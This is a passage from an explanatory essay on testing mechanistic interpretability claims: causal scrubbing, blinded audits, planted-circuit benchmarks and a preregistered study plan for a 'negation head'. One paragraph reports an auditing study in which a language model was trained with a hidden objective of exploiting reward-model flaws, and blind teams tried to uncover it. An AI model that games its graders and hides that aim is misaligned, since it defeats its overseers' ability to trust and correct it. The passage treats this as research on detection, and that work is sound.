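Bugaud makes such tests the first stage of a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. In this stage, a researcher derives a measurable sign from the proposed mechanism and, without changing it further, uses it to predict which unseen networks have the mechanism. The researcher then intervenes on the mechanism at different strengths, with controls. In the last stage, the researcher tests the claim under new conditions without retuning anything.

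Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, which are simple networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The proposed mechanism involves dimensions of that state that don't vary with the input. On 300 fresh networks, the frozen sign had 97.8% precision and 92.0% recall. At those rates, if 100 of the networks had the property, the sign would find 92 of them and raise about two false alarms. Editing the weights broke the mechanism in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests on networks scaled up 12.5 times.

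Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 missed their preregistered thresholds, so the thresholds were more than a formality. Some of the 13 may still be true, since a true hypothesis can miss a strict threshold.

The procedure requires training hundreds of networks, which is feasible for tiny ones but not for large language models. It also tests claims about a population of networks, while most circuit papers make a claim about a single network. For GPT-2 small, a modest version is possible using the five similar models that He and colleagues studied.

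### Causal scrubbing

A precise hypothesis implies that many changes to a network's activations should leave its behaviour unchanged. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to make those changes systematically and check whether the behaviour persists. The method guards against explanations that sound specific but that the analyst has tested only in a few convenient places.

One of its examples is a network that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. Component C reads the third number and doesn't matter.

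Take the input (5, 0, 7), for which the answer is "yes". The algorithm works backwards from the output and, for each component, draws a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent:

| Component | What the replacement must share | Possible draw |
|---|---|---|
| D | At least one of the first two numbers is above 3 | (2, 8, 1) |
| A | The first number is 3 or less, as in (2, 8, 1) | (1, 9, 4) |
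| B | The second number is above 3, as in (2, 8, 1) | (6, 5, 2) |
| C | Nothing | (7, 7, 7) |

The network now computes A with 1 as the first number, B with 5 as the second and C with 7 as the third, and D combines the results. If the hypothesis is right, the answer is still "yes", although none of these numbers comes from its original position in (5, 0, 7). The algorithm repeats this for many inputs and compares the network's average performance with its normal performance.

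Now suppose the hypothesis is wrong and the network answers "yes" when any of the three numbers is above 3. For the input (1, 2, 0), the algorithm may draw a 7 for C, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Over many draws, such changes lower performance.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A hypothesis that named three attention heads and what they compute recovered 93% of performance, where 0% corresponds to shuffled labels. Adding claims about how those heads get their information lowered this to 72%, so some of the details were wrong. The method also weakened the case for an attractive explanation of induction heads. In a model with two attention layers, a simple account that describes well what such heads do recovered only 35% of performance.

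After several revisions, the hypothesis recovered 86%. Most of the revisions let information flow through additional pathways, which the algorithm then stopped disrupting. Part of the improvement may therefore come from making the hypothesis less specific. In the extreme case, the hypothesis that the output depends on the input permits no replacements and always recovers 100%, so a score means little without a statement of how much the hypothesis rules out.

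A specific hypothesis can also pass even if it is wrong. If the inputs are whole numbers and the dataset contains no 3s, "greater than 2" and "greater than 3" divide the inputs identically, so the method cannot distinguish them. Similarly, it cannot distinguish "negation" from "contains the word 'not'" if every prompt has both or neither.

Omissions can cancel out too. Suppose three groups of heads add 3, 1 and −1 to the logit difference, for a total of 3. If a hypothesis includes only the first group, the algorithm scrambles the other two, which then contribute nothing on average. The total is still 3, so the hypothesis seems complete even though it omits two of the three groups. Redwood Research cites the negative name movers in the IOI circuit as real heads that could hide such an omission. It suggests letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis in whatever way changes the score most,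 which would expose the missing groups.

Analysts can also bias a result by choosing when to stop collecting prompts. If they recalculate an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every batch and stop when it looks favourable, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* offers intervals that remain valid whenever the analyst stops, and demonstrates them on IOI circuits. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones on the same prompts, and they bound the score but do not test the interpretation.

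### Teams that don't know the answer

Blinding removes investigators' expectations about what they will find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever reward models, the automatic graders used in training, would score highly, including exploiting the graders' flaws. Four teams that didn't know this objective then investigated the model.

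Three of the four teams found what the organisers had planted in the model. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, searches through the data and conversations designed to expose odd behaviour. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed. Because the organisers already knew the answer, they could not have mistaken a persuasive but false story for a success.

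This is good evidence that blind investigators can find a planted objective, but weaker evidence that circuit analysis helps them do it, because reading the training data may have helped more than looking inside the network. All the teams investigated the same model, which did have a hidden objective. To learn how often investigators see one that isn't there, the organisers would have had to include ordinary models without telling the teams which were which.

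Nobody knows how most circuits really work, but an analyst can still be partly blinded. A colleague could mix the attention patterns of a head thought to handle negation with those of nine other heads, remove the labels, and ask the analyst to say what each head does. If the analyst also sees negation in three of the other nine, the original pattern was less distinctive than it seemed. This takes a colleague's time, and it works only once because the analyst soon learns to recognise the head.

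Independent teams protect against one person's preference, but they can share a mistake, especially if they all start from the same published circuit.

### Networks with planted circuits

A method that finds a circuit where none exists, or misses one that does, will mislead even a blinded analyst. Researchers can check for these errors by testing the method on networks whose circuits they already know. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023), translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. These weights are unusually tidy, so Gupta and colleagues (2024) built InterpBench, a collection of trained transformers. They rewarded each network for following a chosen algorithm and penalised it when components outside the planned circuit affected the output.

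In networks with planted circuits, Miller and colleagues found that a search can look poor merely because it uses a different kind of ablation from the one that defines the correct circuit. Sharkey and colleagues list the need for a wider range of such networks among the field's open problems.

Success on planted circuits may not carry over to ordinary models, because the designers removed what makes those models difficult. The penalty in InterpBench discourages backup pathways, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. A compiled network performs one task, whereas a language model performs a vast number and may use the same components for many of them. Both compiled circuits passed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, while the IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Failure on a planted circuit is therefore more informative than success, because a method that can't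 find a circuit in a simple network is unlikely to find one in a more complicated network.

Even when designers plant a known circuit in a network, a different algorithm may fit the finished weights equally well, as two formulas did in the XOR networks. Scoring a method against the planted circuit would then count a valid alternative as an error.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) also compares methods on ordinary language models, using four tasks and five models. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm. In the first track, the best methods either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep. In the second, distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than neurons.

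A shared benchmark makes it harder to test a new method only on the tasks that suit it. But no one knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so on those models the first track scores methods on faithfulness, which has its own weaknesses. The winning method in the second track learns its alignment from the variable that the researchers propose, so its success partly reflects that supervision. The benchmark can show which method best finds a proposed variable, but not whether the researchers proposed the right one.

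### Judging an explanation by its use

Some researchers would rather ask whether an explanation helps with a practical task than whether it captures the true mechanism. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that they designed a workshop programme around the debate between this pragmatic approach and more ambitious ones. Sharkey and colleagues' test is whether interpretability achieves engineering goals better than methods that don't use the network's internals.

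Another safeguard is to test whether a circuit is useful in practice, since the result doesn't depend on anyone finding the explanation of the circuit convincing. If a negation circuit is supposed to help repair a model's mistakes with "not", the analyst can compare the repaired model with one that has only had extra training on such sentences. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents a software toolkit that supports similar comparisons between components chosen from a circuit and components chosen by conventional methods. It reports that circuit guidance beat matched baselines in some cases but not in others.

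This standard is sensible for someone who wants a better model, but as a test of whether an explanation is true, it can pass false explanations and reject true ones. A patch along a dormant pathway can steer a model very effectively even though the model never uses that pathway on ordinary prompts. In Phi-4, Agarwal and colleagues found the late layers that write the sign but could hardly change the sign by intervening there, apparently because about 15 layers write it redundantly. One of their successful interventions, on determinants, flipped 35% of Llama's wrong minus signs but also spoiled 95% of the correct ones, so the direction controlled minus signs in general and had little to do with errors.

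The practical test can be biased too. An analyst who spends three weeks tuning the circuit-based repair and an afternoon on the alternative will probably find that circuits help. The preregistration should therefore specify the task, the baseline and how much tuning each method gets.

### A study plan for the negation head

The analyst can combine several of these safeguards, starting by writing down what each explanation predicts when the head is intact rather than ablated. "Push" means a shift towards the opposite adjective.

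| First sentence | It handles negation | It reacts to "not" | It dampens the latest adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is not open. | Push | Push | Push |
| The door is never open. | Push | None | Push |
| The door is not only open but wide open. | None | Push | Push |
| The door is now open. | None | None | Push |

The second and third rows do most of the work. If the head handles negation, the push should be larger after "never" than after "not only". If it reacts to "not", the order should reverse, and if it dampens the latest adjective, neither should win consistently. The plan turns this into commitments:

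| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | After the analyst freezes the plan, a colleague who doesn't know which head is involved writes 100 sets of these four sentences, with new nouns and adjectives. The analyst drops none of them. |
| Measure | The logit of the opposite adjective minus that of the named one, with the head intact, minus the same difference under mean ablation. The average covers all four kinds of sentence equally. The paper also reports each logit separately. |
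| Null model | The same script scores every head in 199 copies of the model with random weights, in raw logits. At most 9 copies may contain a head whose extra push on negated sentences matches the real one. |
| Pass mark | The push is larger after "never" than after "not only" in at least 80 of the 100 sets. It averages at least 0.5 logits for each kind of negated sentence, and no more than a quarter of the smaller of these averages for either other kind. |
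| Withdrawal | The analyst gives up the label "negation head" if the head misses any part of the pass mark or fails the comparison with the null model. |
| Unscoreable | The intact model itself doesn't prefer the opposite adjective in most of the negated sentences, so there is no behaviour to explain. |

The thresholds are arbitrary, but the analyst can calculate beforehand how likely a head is to pass the first one, which requires "never" to beat "not only" in at least 80 of 100 sets. If "never" wins in 90% of all possible sets, the head will pass more than 99% of the time. If the true figure is 70%, it will pass about 2% of the time. A head that merely dampens adjectives, with a true figure near 50%, has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

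The null model is the most demanding part. Each of the 400 prompts needs one intact run and 144 ablated ones, so 200 networks require 11.6 million runs. The runs are short and the model is small, but for a large model the analyst would have to use fewer networks. Writing the prompts would take the colleague perhaps a day.

### Errors that would survive the plan

The plan could reject a true label. If another head takes over when the analyst ablates this one, the head's effect will seem small and the analyst will reject the label, even though the head normally performs the labeled function. Ablating likely backups at the same time would help, but the analyst first has to find them.

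A label could also pass the planned test under mean ablation but fail if activations from another prompt were used instead. Requiring it to pass both ways would be stricter but would double the work. And since the model is public, nobody can prove that the analyst didn't try similar sentences before registering the plan. Testing on the colleague's prompts makes such trials less useful to the analyst, but they could still help.

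The colleague and the analyst may also overlook the same cases. Both will probably think of "not" and "never" before "hardly" or "failed to", and both chose to study a behaviour that people can describe simply. A head that passes the test on these four kinds of sentence may behave quite differently in ordinary text.

Non-identifiability would remain even if everyone followed the plan perfectly. Suppose an MLP in an earlier layer computes that "never open" means "closed", and the head only moves the result to the last position. Ablating the head removes the result whether the head computed it or moved it, so both explanations predict the same outcome in every row. The head passes the test, and an analyst who expected a negation head has no reason to consider that it might only move the result. Testing another 10,000 sentences of the same four kinds would not distinguish the two explanations.

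Testing whether a head does the work itself or depends on an earlier MLP takes a different kind of experiment, such as replacing the head's input from the MLP while leaving the sentence unchanged. If the head's effect on the output disappears, the head depends on work done earlier. The analyst would then have to ask the same question about the MLP, and about any other set of components that could supply the head with the same signal.
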